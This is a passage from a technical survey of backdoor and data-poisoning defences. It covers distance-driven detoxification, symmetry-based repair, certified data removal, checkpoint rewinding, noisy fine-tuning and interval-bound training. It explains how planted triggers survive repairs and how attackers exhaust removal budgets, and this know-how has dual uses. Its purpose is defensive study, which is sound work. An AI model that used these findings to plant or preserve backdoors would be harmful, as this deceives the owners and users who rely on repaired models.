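### Pushing a poisoned model away from its old weights

Wei, Liu and Zha tested the idea on actual backdoors in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024). They first fine-tuned poisoned image classifiers on clean images, then followed the line from the poisoned weights through the fine-tuned ones and out the other side:

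w(t) = w_poisoned + t(w_fine-tuned − w_poisoned), for t from 0 to 2

At t = 1, where fine-tuning had stopped, the trigger still worked for most of the four attacks tested. Slightly beyond that point, the attack success rate fell sharply, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

Their method, D3, therefore looks for weights as far as possible from the poisoned ones, on condition that the average loss on clean data stays below a limit ε. It works as follows:

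1. Choose which weights count towards the distance. The researchers used only the linear layers, because pushing all the weights away could make the model overfit a small clean dataset. In their main classifier, that means the final layer, with about 5,000 of the model's 11 million weights.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers −distance + λ·max(0, clean loss − ε). The second term is a penalty that applies only when the clean loss is over the limit, and λ sets its strength.
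3. Rescale the chosen weights to their original overall size, so that making them all larger doesn't count as progress.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of passes through the clean data.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and the defender had 2,500 clean images. The table gives the results for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Success rate, no repair | After plain fine-tuning | After D3 | Change in ordinary accuracy with D3 (points) |
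|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 95.03% | 1.48% | 0.74% | −0.55 |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blended) | 99.92% | 96.11% | 0.22% | −1.18 |
| Slight bending of the image (WaNet) | 89.73% | 17.10% | 0.04% | +2.06 |
| Smooth, faint pattern (LF) | 99.28% | 78.44% | 1.31% | −0.82 |
| A different trigger for each image (Input-aware) | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.06% | +2.29 |

Wei and colleagues also considered an attacker who expects this defence and trains the model into a flat region, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the backdoor. At the strongest setting, plain fine-tuning left attack success rates of 21% to 82% across three attacks, while D3 kept all three below 3%. D3 also worked with 2,500 computer-generated images in place of real ones.

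This is strong evidence that D3 works on these attacks, but it relies on the attack success rate, which the researchers could measure because they knew the triggers. When they raised λ from 10 to 40 to protect ordinary accuracy, the success rate of the Blended attack rose from 0.22% to 23.36%. An owner who didn't know the trigger couldn't have measured that increase, and would have no threshold for how far the weights must move to distinguish the good setting from the bad one.

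The paper's theoretical argument doesn't supply a threshold either. It assumes that the poisoned weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, meaning the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. If the weights then move by Δ, the backdoor loss rises by approximately

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how the loss curves in each direction. Going twice as far in the same direction would quadruple the rise, which fits what the researchers saw beyond t = 1. But at a minimum, the curvature in a given direction can be zero. The approximation then predicts no rise at all, however far the weights go. It is also reliable only close to the poisoned weights, while the whole purpose of D3 is to get far away from them.

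### Using a shuffled copy of the model

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), another way to get out of the poisoned model's basin. TSC uses the fact that shuffling neurons changes the weights but not the outputs.

1. Copy the poisoned model and shuffle the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible.
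2. Join the two models with a curve, w(t) = (1 − t)²w_A + 2t(1 − t)m + t²w_B, where w_A and w_B are the two models. Train the middle point m on clean data so that models along the curve have a low clean loss.
3. Take the model at t = 0.4. The backdoor is usually much weaker there, but ordinary accuracy has fallen too.
4. Shuffle this model's neurons to match the original's again, then train a second curve from the original to it. The model at t = 0.4 on the second curve recovers much of the accuracy.
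5. Fine-tune briefly and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

Peng and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 15%, and TSC did so against every attack in their main tests. On CIFAR-10, with a clean dataset 5% the size of the training set, the rates after repair ranged from 1.1% to 12.5%. On ImageNet100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, they ranged from 0.1% to 12.6%, and ordinary accuracy usually fell by about 4 to 9 percentage points. At a rate of 12.5%, the trigger still works on one image in eight, so a 15% threshold is too lenient for an owner who wants to prove removal.

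Peng and colleagues compared TSC with an older method that also trains a curve on clean data, but joins the poisoned model to a slightly fine-tuned copy in the same basin. Against the Blended attack with 5% poisoned data, the older method reduced the success rate only from 99.6% to 99.0%. TSC reduced it to 10.5%, so starting from a distant copy evidently helps.

The first step of TSC changes the copy's weights a lot but repairs nothing. If the owner stopped there, they would measure a large distance, but the trigger would work exactly as before. The repair happens only when the method trains the curve between the two copies.

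The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, shuffling the copy raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. This is weaker than the abstract's claim of a proof that TSC raises the loss on poisoned samples. The loss can stay low even when its upper bound rises, so the proof doesn't rule out a curve along which the backdoor still works.

### A large move can leave the backdoor, and a small one can remove it

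A model with three weights is enough to show why distance moved can't prove removal. Suppose a mail filter delivers a message if this score is positive:

score = w₁ · content + w₂ · trigger + w₃ · unused

The first feature measures how legitimate the text looks. The second is 1 if the message contains the attacker's phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The third is always 0. The poisoned weights are (1, 5, 0), so a scam whose first feature is −3 scores −3 without the phrase, and the filter blocks it. If the scammer adds the phrase, the score rises to 2 and the scam gets through.

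Changing the weights to (1, 5, 100) moves them a distance of 100, but every message keeps the same score and the phrase still works. Changing them to (1, 0, 0) instead moves them a distance of only 5 and removes the backdoor completely.

Real networks can have unused weights too. If a neuron outputs zero for every input the model receives, the weights on its outgoing connections can take any value without affecting the model's answers.

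Even weights that the model does use can change a lot without changing the outputs. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two layers of this kind computes V·ReLU(Ux), where x is the input and U and V are the layers' weights. Since ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z),

(V/10) · ReLU(10Ux) = V · ReLU(Ux)

Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10, along with any constants that layer adds, and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 therefore changes no output. A factor of 1,000 moves the weights much further, so an owner could report almost any distance without repairing anything.

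How far the weights move can sometimes show that a repair has failed, though. In the mail filter, the attacker's phrase adds 5 to the score, so no change shorter than 5 can reduce its effect to zero. More generally, if a trigger's effect on the output can change by at most K for each unit of distance in the weights, and a repair needs to reduce that effect by E, then moving the weights less than E/K leaves some of the backdoor in place. This fits the results for SCRUB, but K is hard to calculate for a deep network, and a safe estimate would probably be so large that hardly any repair would fall short of the minimum distance.

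### Retraining on the same poisoned data

If an owner retrains from new random weights on the same poisoned data, the final weights will also be very far from the old ones, but the new model will learn the backdoor again.

Two models trained from independent random starting weights begin far apart. Two lists of millions of independent random numbers centred on zero are almost perpendicular, so if each has length r, they lie about 1.4r apart. Training then changes both sets of weights, but there is no reason to expect the second run to arrange its neurons in the same way as the first. This is true whether the owner retrains on clean or poisoned data, so the distance from the old model can't show whether the new one is clean.

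Goel and colleagues' classifiers that relearned the white-patch backdoor after retraining are presumably a real case of this.

A loss barrier doesn't prove that the poison is gone. Peng and colleagues explain that the loss between two independently trained networks can be high simply because the networks arrange their neurons differently. A poisoned model trained from a new random start could therefore pass both tests that predicted resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments.

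This is consistent with their results, because they compared repairs that all started from the same model and tried to remove the same images. Among those repairs, a larger change in the weights usually meant more thorough unlearning. That correlation doesn't hold for every way of producing a large change, and it is least trustworthy when the owner has chosen the repair to produce one.

### Measuring the angle instead of the distance

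Measuring the angle between the old and new weights eliminates some of the counterexamples, because scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change the angle. D3 does something similar by holding the overall size of the chosen weights fixed. If that size is r and the angle is θ, the distance moved is 2r·sin(θ/2), which increases only when the angle does.

Here is how the mail filter's poisoned weights, (1, 5, 0), compare with three alternatives:

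| New weights | Distance moved | Angle | Change in the trigger's weight | Does the phrase still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 50, 0) | 45.9 | 0° | +45 | Yes |
| (1, 5, 100) | 100 | 87° | 0 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 79° | −5 | No |

Multiplying every weight by ten gives an angle of zero, which is correct because that change achieves nothing. But the useless change to the third weight produces a larger angle than the real repair.

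In a network with several layers, an owner would also have to account for the scaling of individual neurons. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the angle of each layer's weights but not the network's outputs. The owner can fix this by scaling every neuron to a standard size before measuring the angle. Even then, the angle would guarantee that the backdoor is gone only if someone proved that no model beyond a certain angle can both work well on clean data and have the backdoor. The mail filter is a counterexample, so the proof would need further assumptions about the model.

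### Matching the neurons first

An owner can remove the effect of shuffling by matching up the two models' neurons before measuring the distance. Peng and colleagues do this by running clean images through both models. For each layer, they choose the shuffle P that minimises

Σ ‖x_A − P·x_B‖²

where x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the same image, and the sum runs over all the images. This should reveal that the shuffled copy in the first step of TSC is really the original model.

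Matching is less dependable for neurons that respond only to the trigger, which are the ones that matter most here. They are inactive on clean images, so those images give no information about which neurons to match them with. Matching also doesn't address unused weights, and it can't show whether a separately retrained model learned from poisoned data.

To prove that the repair had changed more than the arrangement of the weights, the owner would have to show that the distance stays large under every shuffle and rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged. They would still need to show separately that the change had removed the backdoor.

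### Looking at which weights moved

Total distance combines changes to the backdoor with changes to everything else. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, looked at individual neurons instead. They trained a poisoned image classifier to fail on clean images and added up the absolute changes in each neuron's weights. They then did the same while training the classifier to stop responding to the trigger. The neurons that changed most in one case also tended to change most in the other.

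This gives an owner who doesn't know the trigger some idea of where the backdoor is. The repair returns to the original poisoned model and sets to zero the most-changed weights in the neurons that changed most. It then fine-tunes the model on clean data with a penalty on large gradients. Lin and colleagues added the penalty because plain fine-tuning can bring the backdoor back, much as it brought back the unlearned aeroplanes.

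The correlation helps with choosing which weights to edit, but it doesn't prove that the edit found all of the backdoor. The researchers illustrate the correlation with the last convolutional layer of a classifier whose training data was 10% poisoned. To guarantee removal, the correlation would have to hold for every backdoor an attacker might plant, including one designed to avoid it.

An owner who knows the trigger can get a more precise measure by looking only at movement along the trigger's direction, which in the mail filter is the change in w₂. This measure correctly counts (1, 5, 100) as no removal and (1, 0, 0) as full removal, though it still needs adjusting for scale, as the first row of the table shows.

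In a deep network, let E(w) be the average difference that adding the trigger makes to the attacker's preferred output. After a change Δ in the weights,

E(w + Δ) ≈ E(w) + ∇E(w)ᵀΔ

The last term is the movement that matters for this trigger. But the formula is reliable only for small changes, and a repair like D3 makes large ones. An owner who knows the trigger is better off running the repaired model and measuring E directly. They can also fine-tune a copy on clean data and measure E again to check that the backdoor isn't dormant. If the trigger is unknown, a guarantee would need a limit on E that holds for every trigger the attacker could have used.

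### Measuring changes in behaviour

Rescaling and shuffling aren't a problem for a measure that ignores the weights and compares behaviour. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, define such a measure, the backdoor distance. It compares the task that a clean model should learn with the task that the attacker wants the model to learn. Each task is a probability distribution over inputs and answers, and the distance between the distributions D and D′ is

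d(D, D′) = sup_h [E_D h(x, y) − E_D′ h(x, y)]

Here h is any function that gives each pair of input x and answer y a score between 0 and 1. E is the average score, and "sup" means the largest difference any such function can achieve. The result is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Tang and colleagues prove that, under a condition most attacks should meet, this distance depends only on the inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger never appears in ordinary data, the distance is roughly the share of triggered examples in the attacker's distribution. A backdoor planted with 1% poisoned data would have a distance of only about 0.01, even if the trigger worked every time.

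A small distance between the two tasks doesn't show that a model is safe. Tang and colleagues report that backdoors with smaller distances are harder to detect, and they built an attack that keeps the distance under a chosen limit. Their measure compares the two tasks, so it doesn't give the minimum distance a repair must move the weights. To use it as proof, an owner would have to examine triggered inputs separately from ordinary ones, which requires knowing the trigger or covering every possible one.

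### Checking the path between two models

The remaining option is to measure the loss along a path from the poisoned model to the repaired one. A barrier in the clean loss doesn't prove that the repair removed the backdoor, even if the two models are in different basins, because a copy of the poisoned model with its neurons shuffled can also lie in a different basin and have exactly the same backdoor.

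A repair can also work without crossing a barrier. The mail filter's scores for messages without the attacker's phrase stay the same along the straight line from (1, 5, 0) to (1, 0, 0), so the clean loss is constant. The phrase gradually loses its effect along this line, and the filter blocks the scam again from t = 0.4.

Comparing the repaired model with a clean retrained one is no more conclusive. Cheng and Amiri measured forgetting along the line between the weights of unlearned and retrained language models, and found that most unlearned models weren't smoothly connected to retrained ones. They infer that the two kinds of model work differently inside, but that difference doesn't show whether either still depends on the removed data.

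Models on a smooth path can also differ in important ways. In one test, Cheng and Amiri joined two unlearned models by a curve along which the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed. But a measure of privacy leakage, for which values near zero are best, ranged from −100 to +100 along it.

Another of their results suggests that something other than distance can make a model resist relearning. In an experiment on unlearning cybersecurity material, they averaged several models from such a curve. When fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the averaged model recovered less of that material than a model from the standard method did. They attribute the improvement to a smoother loss around the averaged weights.

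Measuring the loss on triggered inputs along the path would be more useful, and the D3 and TSC papers do this to analyze their methods. But this requires the trigger, and the owner will deploy only one of the models on the path. A guarantee would have to cover that model regardless of the path that led to it, which is one reason why proofs for known poisoned records start from the distance to a clean model.

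## What can be guaranteed when the poisoned records are known?

An owner who has identified the poisoned records can sometimes prove, without retraining, that a repaired model is close to the one that retraining on the clean data would produce. The owner calculates a limit on how far apart the two models can be and adds enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. For simple models, this takes a fraction of a second and lowers accuracy by a few points. For deep networks, the savings over retraining have been much smaller, or the guarantee has relied on estimates.

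### What certified removal means

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways of producing a model. The owner can train on all the data and then remove certain records, or train only on the retained data. Both involve some randomness, so each can produce many different models, some more probable than others. A repair achieves certified removal if, for every set T of models,

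P(repaired model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(clean retrained model is in T) + δ

and the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two kinds of model apart. When both are zero there is no difference at all, which is what retraining from scratch achieves. The inequality comes from differential privacy, a technique for training a model without revealing whether a given person's record was in the data.

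For a poisoning attack, T can be the set of all models that give the attacker's answer to a particular triggered input. Averaging over many such inputs gives

attack success rate after repair ≤ e^ε · (rate after clean retraining) + δ

The owner doesn't have to know the trigger, because the inequality holds for every T. Distance moved could never provide that.

The attacker must choose the attack before the owner draws the noise. An attacker who can study the repaired weights first may find an input that happens to fool this particular model. The inequality still applies, but it then compares the attacker's success with what the same attacker could achieve after studying a clean retrained model, and attackers can often fool clean models too. The rate is also an average over all the noise the owner might have drawn, so one unlucky draw could be worse.

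The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. If an attack works on 1% of inputs after clean retraining, its success rate after unlearning can be at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the limit is 148%, so there is no guarantee for this attack.

### From a small gradient to a guarantee

The method is easiest to derive for a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least some constant λ in every direction. Logistic regression with weight decay has such a loss, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so there is only one set of clean weights. F denotes the average loss on the retained data, including the weight decay.

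The poisoned weights are at the lowest point of the loss on the full dataset, but not of F, which leaves out the poisoned records. A Newton step uses the slope and the curvature to jump towards the new lowest point:

w_repaired = w_poisoned − H⁻¹ ∇F(w_poisoned)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at the poisoned weights. If F were exactly quadratic, the step would land on the clean weights. That is the case in least-squares regression, so a single step there is as good as retraining. With other losses, the curvature changes along the way and the step misses slightly.

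The owner can limit the size of the miss without knowing where the clean weights are. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl, and its length grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from there. So

‖w_repaired − w_clean‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w_repaired)‖ / λ

and the owner can compute the right-hand side from the repaired model and the retained data.

The last step is to hide the remaining distance. If it is at most Δ, the owner adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

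σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This is a standard result from differential privacy for ε up to 1, and *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) also uses it. The noise turns each set of weights into a cloud of possible models. If the clouds are much wider than the gap between their centres, a model drawn from one could almost as easily have come from the other.

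Suppose the gradient after the Newton step has length 0.001 and λ is 0.01. The repaired weights are then at most 0.1 from the clean ones. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.97 per weight. An attack that works on 1% of inputs after clean retraining will work on at most about 1.65% after the repair. (Strictly, the 1% has to be the rate for a clean model with the same amount of noise in its weights.)

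In a model with a million weights, the noise needed to hide a distance of 0.1 has a total length of about 0.97 × √1,000,000, or 970, which is nearly 10,000 times the distance. The noise that Siddiqui and colleagues added to ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of only 0.02. For noise that small to be enough here, the owner would have to show that the repaired weights were within about 0.002 of the clean ones.

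Removal can limit the poison's effect on a linear model without the noise, as long as the weights end up close to those of a clean model, trained without the poisoned records. If every input has length at most 1 and the two sets of weights are 0.1 apart, the models' scores differ by at most 0.1, whether or not the input contains a trigger. The poison can then change the answer only where the clean model's score is within 0.1 of the decision threshold.

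Guo and colleagues need noise because they are mainly concerned with privacy. In their linear regression example, each training record affects only its own weight, which is exactly zero without that record. Even a tiny value left after removal therefore reveals that the record was in the data, though a value that small would be of little use to a poisoner. The owner of a deep network usually has no useful limit on how much the outputs change as the weights change, and the noise makes such a limit unnecessary.

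### Adding the noise during training

Guo and colleagues add noise during the original training, before any removal is requested, by including a random term, bᵀw, in the loss. A later Newton step to remove records leaves a small gradient u, so the repaired weights don't quite minimize this loss on the remaining data. But they exactly minimize the loss with slightly different noise, b − u. If b − u was almost as likely to be drawn as b, retraining without the removed records would be almost as likely to produce the repaired weights as the repair itself.

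An owner who trained the model in the ordinary way and then discovers an attack can't use this version. They would have to add noise to the finished weights instead.

The noise also limits how many removals the owner can make before retraining. Each removal leaves a little more error in the gradient. The owner adds up the bounds on these errors and has to retrain when the total exceeds a limit set by ε, δ and the amount of noise.

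On small models, removal is much faster than retraining. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. Guo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the output of large pretrained networks. On a million photographs of scenes, a classifier that allowed more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for one that allowed none. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. For a classifier of film reviews that used the output of the language model RoBERTa, removal was 870 times faster than retraining.

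In these last two tests, the guarantee covers only the linear classifier. Guo and colleagues assume that the network beneath it was trained on public data, which nobody will ask them to remove. That assumption is more reasonable for privacy than for poisoning, because attackers can poison public data too.

The worst-case bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of records the owner removes at once, so it is about 62,500 times as large for 250 records as for one. Guo and colleagues calculate a bound several orders of magnitude smaller from the actual data, but it is still well above the true error. The hardest digits to remove were oddly shaped ones, which had the most influence on the weights, and many poisoned records are probably like them.

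### Poison that is expensive to remove

An attacker can also use up the removal budget on purpose. In *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022), the attacker makes small changes to training images so that removing them will produce as much error as possible, then asks the owner to remove them one at a time.

With the handwritten 3s and 8s, the owner could normally process an average of 132 removal requests between retrainings. With the attacker's images, the average fell to about 8, and under some settings every request triggered a retraining. The model's accuracy before the removals was almost the same as without the attack, so the owner couldn't have detected the attack by checking accuracy. The attacker didn't need the owner's training data, because images based on similar data worked just as well. Stronger weight decay raised the average under attack to 512 requests but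 lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 92.0%.

This attack wastes computation but doesn't break the guarantee, because the owner retrains whenever the budget runs out. Marchant and colleagues tested it only on logistic regression, and their attacker's sole aim was delay. They didn't test whether the same records could also plant a backdoor. A repair with a fixed number of steps would avoid the extra computation, since its running time doesn't depend on the records.

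### When the original data are gone

The Newton step needs the curvature of the loss on the retained data, which the owner may not have if another organisation trained the model. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate the curvature from a surrogate dataset with similar statistics. They don't need the retained data for the gradient, because the gradients of all the training records sum to zero at the trained weights. The total for the retained records is therefore the negative of the total for the removed records, so the owner still needs the removed records to calculate it.

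The less the surrogate resembles the original data, the more noise the method adds. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the owner knows the exact statistical distance between the two data distributions. In practice the owner has to estimate that distance, which Basaran and colleagues acknowledge can weaken the guarantee. Their estimate also relies on the trained model, which in this case is poisoned.

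### Why the bound fails for deep networks

A deep network's loss can have many low points, and the gradient is zero at each of them. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² for a single weight w has zero gradient at both w = 1 and w = −1. If the repaired model is at one and the clean model is at the other, they are 2 apart, but dividing the gradient by any λ would give a distance of zero.

Backdoors make this worse. In the simplified backdoor that depends on a single neuron, clean text produces no gradient for the neuron's outgoing weight, v. In a strongly convex model, weight decay adds a gradient of λv, and dividing by λ gives v, so the bound includes the leftover weight. Deep networks use weight decay too, but usually not enough to make the loss strongly convex everywhere, because it curves downwards in some directions.

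Proofs for deep networks therefore need another way to limit the distance between the poisoned model and one trained on clean data. An owner can calculate how far apart the poisoned and clean training runs could have moved, or add enough noise that the starting weights hardly matter.

### Returning to a checkpoint and adding noise

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) calculates the drift between training runs. The owner trains for T steps and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. To remove m of the n records, the owner reloads the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retained data and adds Gaussian noise. Each of the original T steps uses the whole dataset, so the poison has already affected the checkpoint.

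The proof follows the poisoned run alongside an imaginary clean run that starts from the same weights. It makes two assumptions:

- No record's gradient is ever longer than G. Leaving out m records can then push the runs apart only by a limited amount at each step.
- The gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the weights, a property called smoothness. Any existing gap then grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηL per step on the same data.

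The noise must have standard deviation

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

where h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K

At K = T, h(K) is zero and the repair is a full retraining without noise. Before that, the noise falls very slowly. With ηL = 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps and a very small share of removed records, repeating 74% of the training reduces the noise by only about 7.5% compared with adding it to the final weights. Repeating 99% still leaves nearly a tenth of the noise.

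The experiments don't show how well this works with the amount of noise the proof requires. Mu and Klabjan trained ResNet-18 to classify celebrities' faces by gender, then removed 1% to 2% of the data by deleting every photograph of certain people. In their main comparison, they added noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 instead of calculating it from the formula. When they did use the formula, they estimated G and L by sampling. They also trained on large batches instead of the whole dataset.

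The table gives each model's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Repair | Test images | Removed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9844 | 0.9993 |
| Repeat 7–10% of training | 0.9478 | 0.9238 |
| Repeat 74% of training | 0.9534 | 0.8998 |
| Retrain from scratch | 0.9840 | 0.9460 |

The repaired models did worse than the retrained one on both the removed people and the test images, so the noise had probably just damaged the models. The same noise hardly affected the accuracy of a smaller network that predicts the length of hospital stays.

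Mu and Klabjan also explain how to recover an unsaved checkpoint. They run training backwards by solving wₜ = wₜ₊₁ + η∇f(wₜ) for wₜ, where f is the loss on the full dataset. This works for plain gradient descent with a learning rate η below 1/L, but it wouldn't work for a language model trained with AdamW.

### Using enough noise to hide the starting weights

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, assume neither convexity nor smoothness. Their main method is a form of noisy fine-tuning:

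1. If the poisoned weights have a length greater than C₀, scale them down to that length.
2. Compute the gradient on the retained data, and shorten it to length C₁ if it is longer. Call the result g.
3. Update the weights by w ← w − η(g + λw) + ξ, where λ is the weight decay and ξ is Gaussian noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guarantee holds, then fine-tune on the retained data without noise.

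After step 1, the poisoned model and a clean one scaled in the same way are at most 2C₀ apart, whatever the attacker did. The shortened gradients can add at most 2ηC₁ to this gap at each step. Weight decay shrinks the gap, and the noise gradually hides it. Without weight decay, the noise after T steps needs a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

The final fine-tuning doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it uses only retained data. Since the proof allows any starting weights, it should also cover weights that an attacker edited directly, provided the retained data and training code are clean. But the proof compares the repaired model with a clean model after the same noisy steps, so it doesn't guarantee that either is accurate.

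The main tests used tiny networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps. In the CIFAR-10 run they illustrate, the model lost nearly all of its accuracy during this phase, but accuracy recovered quickly during ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

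| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 23% |

An accuracy of 50% is far below the roughly 90% that ResNet-18 reaches on these images. To narrow this gap, Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and applied their method to a three-layer classifier on top of it. This reached 85% on CIFAR-10 in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. As with Guo and colleagues' linear classifiers, the owner has to trust the pretrained network.

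They also tried differentially private training, which adds the noise during the original training so no later removal is needed. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy never exceeded 20%, even at ε = 50, where the guarantee is worthless in practice because e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹.

### Why a guarantee for every starting point saves so little

Noisy fine-tuning did much worse on a larger model. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tested it on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. They attribute the drop to the length of the noise, which is about σ√d for a model with d weights and far larger than the shortened gradients.

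They also argue that a method with this kind of guarantee can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining. A guarantee for every starting point also covers a network with random weights. If the method misses a target accuracy with probability p when it starts from the trained model, then

P(missing the target from random weights) ≤ e^ε · p + 2δ

With ε = 1 and p = 5%, the method would miss the target at most about 14% of the time when started from random weights. The owner could therefore run the same steps on a random network and usually get a good model. That would be retraining, so the repair can't need far fewer steps than the fastest way to retrain.

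The argument applies to methods whose number of steps doesn't depend on the starting weights. It also raises the question of whether the savings on the tiny CIFAR-10 network come, as Koloskova and colleagues think, from useful information that remains in the noisy model and that fine-tuning quickly recovers. If the repaired network reliably reached 50% accuracy in 23 epochs, an untrained network should nearly always have done so too after the same noisy steps.

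Dolgova and Stich avoid the problem by giving up a guarantee that holds for every starting point. They replace the worst-case distance, 2C₀, with an estimate of the original model's actual distance from the clean retrained one. They also add noise to only one block of weights at a time. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the repair took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

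To get the estimate, they trained ten pairs of models, with and without the kind of records to be removed, and chose a cautiously high value. This could be worthwhile for an owner who expects many similar removals, but it is awkward after a poisoning attack. Calibrating with ordinary records may give too low an estimate, because poisoned records moved the weights much further than clean ones in Pawelczyk and colleagues' logistic regression test. Calibrating with the actual poisoned records requires training clean models anyway.

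Guo and Cao found a related weakness in methods based on Newton steps, which usually assume that the removed records are a random sample. When most of the removed records come from one group or topic, the retained data have a different distribution, and a single Newton step is less accurate. The provable bound becomes looser, so the owner has to add more noise. In tests of an existing method on a small CIFAR-10 network, performance fell further below that of retraining as this shift grew.

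Their alternative takes several shorter steps, each within a region where the curvature estimate is reliable. The bound depends on how smooth the loss is in each region, which they suggest estimating in practice. This problem is relevant to poisoning because poisoned records are rarely a random sample, although removing 250 documents from billions would barely change the overall distribution.

### Poisoned records missing from the list

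All these proofs compare the repaired model with one trained on the retained data, which still contain any poison the owner has missed.

If the backdoor survives retraining on those data, as it did in Goel and colleagues' white-patch tests, the guarantee can show that it also survives the repair. Suppose the trigger works on 99% of images in the retrained model and fails on 1%. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, it can fail on at most about 1.65% of images after the repair, so a valid certificate proves that the backdoor still works at least 98% of the time. To rule out a surviving backdoor, a proof would have to cover every small set of records that the attacker might have added, including any that nobody has found.

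## What can be guaranteed when the poisoned records are unknown?

An owner who can't list the poisoned records can still ask how much any small set of training records could have changed the model's answers. The guarantee is then that the model answers a given input as it would have without the attack, whichever k training records the attacker added or altered. The owner has to choose k, because the method can't determine how many records were poisoned. If the owner assumes 100 and the attacker poisoned 250, the guarantee doesn't apply.

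### Carrying a range for every weight through training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT; Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the weights that training could have produced from any allowed version of the data. There are too many versions to try one by one, so AGT keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each weight. It assumes that the starting weights, the order of the records and the training settings stay the same whatever the attacker does.

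Suppose the attacker could have replaced up to k records, and training uses batches of b records. AGT then works as follows:

1. Give every weight a range of zero width at its starting value.
2. Take the next batch. For each record, compute the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the ranges could produce.
3. Find the highest possible average gradient for each weight, g_high. To do this, drop the k records with the lowest gradients and give their replacements the largest gradient that training allows, κ. Find the lowest possible average, g_low, in the opposite way.
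4. Change each weight's range from [w_low, w_high] to [w_low − ηg_high, w_high − ηg_low], where η is the learning rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.
6. Run the model on an input, using the ranges in place of single weights. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed poisoning could have changed the answer.

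Step 3 needs the limit κ because a record can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Training therefore has to clip every gradient to between −κ and κ, and the guarantee covers only models trained this way.

As an example of the last step, suppose AGT bounds the earlier mail filter's weight on the message's content between 0.9 and 1.1, and its weight on the attacker's phrase between −0.5 and 0.5. A scam that contains the phrase and has a content feature of −3 then scores at most 0.9 × (−3) + 0.5 = −2.2, so the filter blocks it whichever k records the attacker replaced.

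An owner who doesn't know the trigger can let the input vary too, by up to a chosen amount. This covers every trigger that changes the input by no more than that amount.

### Where the bounds become too loose

With plain gradient descent, AGT's ranges never get narrower. When the attacker can replace records, each step widens every range by at least 2ηkκ/b. For example, with a learning rate of η = 0.1, κ = 1 and k = 10 poisoned records in batches of b = 1,000, each step adds at least 0.002. After 10,000 steps, every weight's range is at least 20 wide, and the ranges allow almost any prediction. This fits Sosnin and colleagues' experience that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data.

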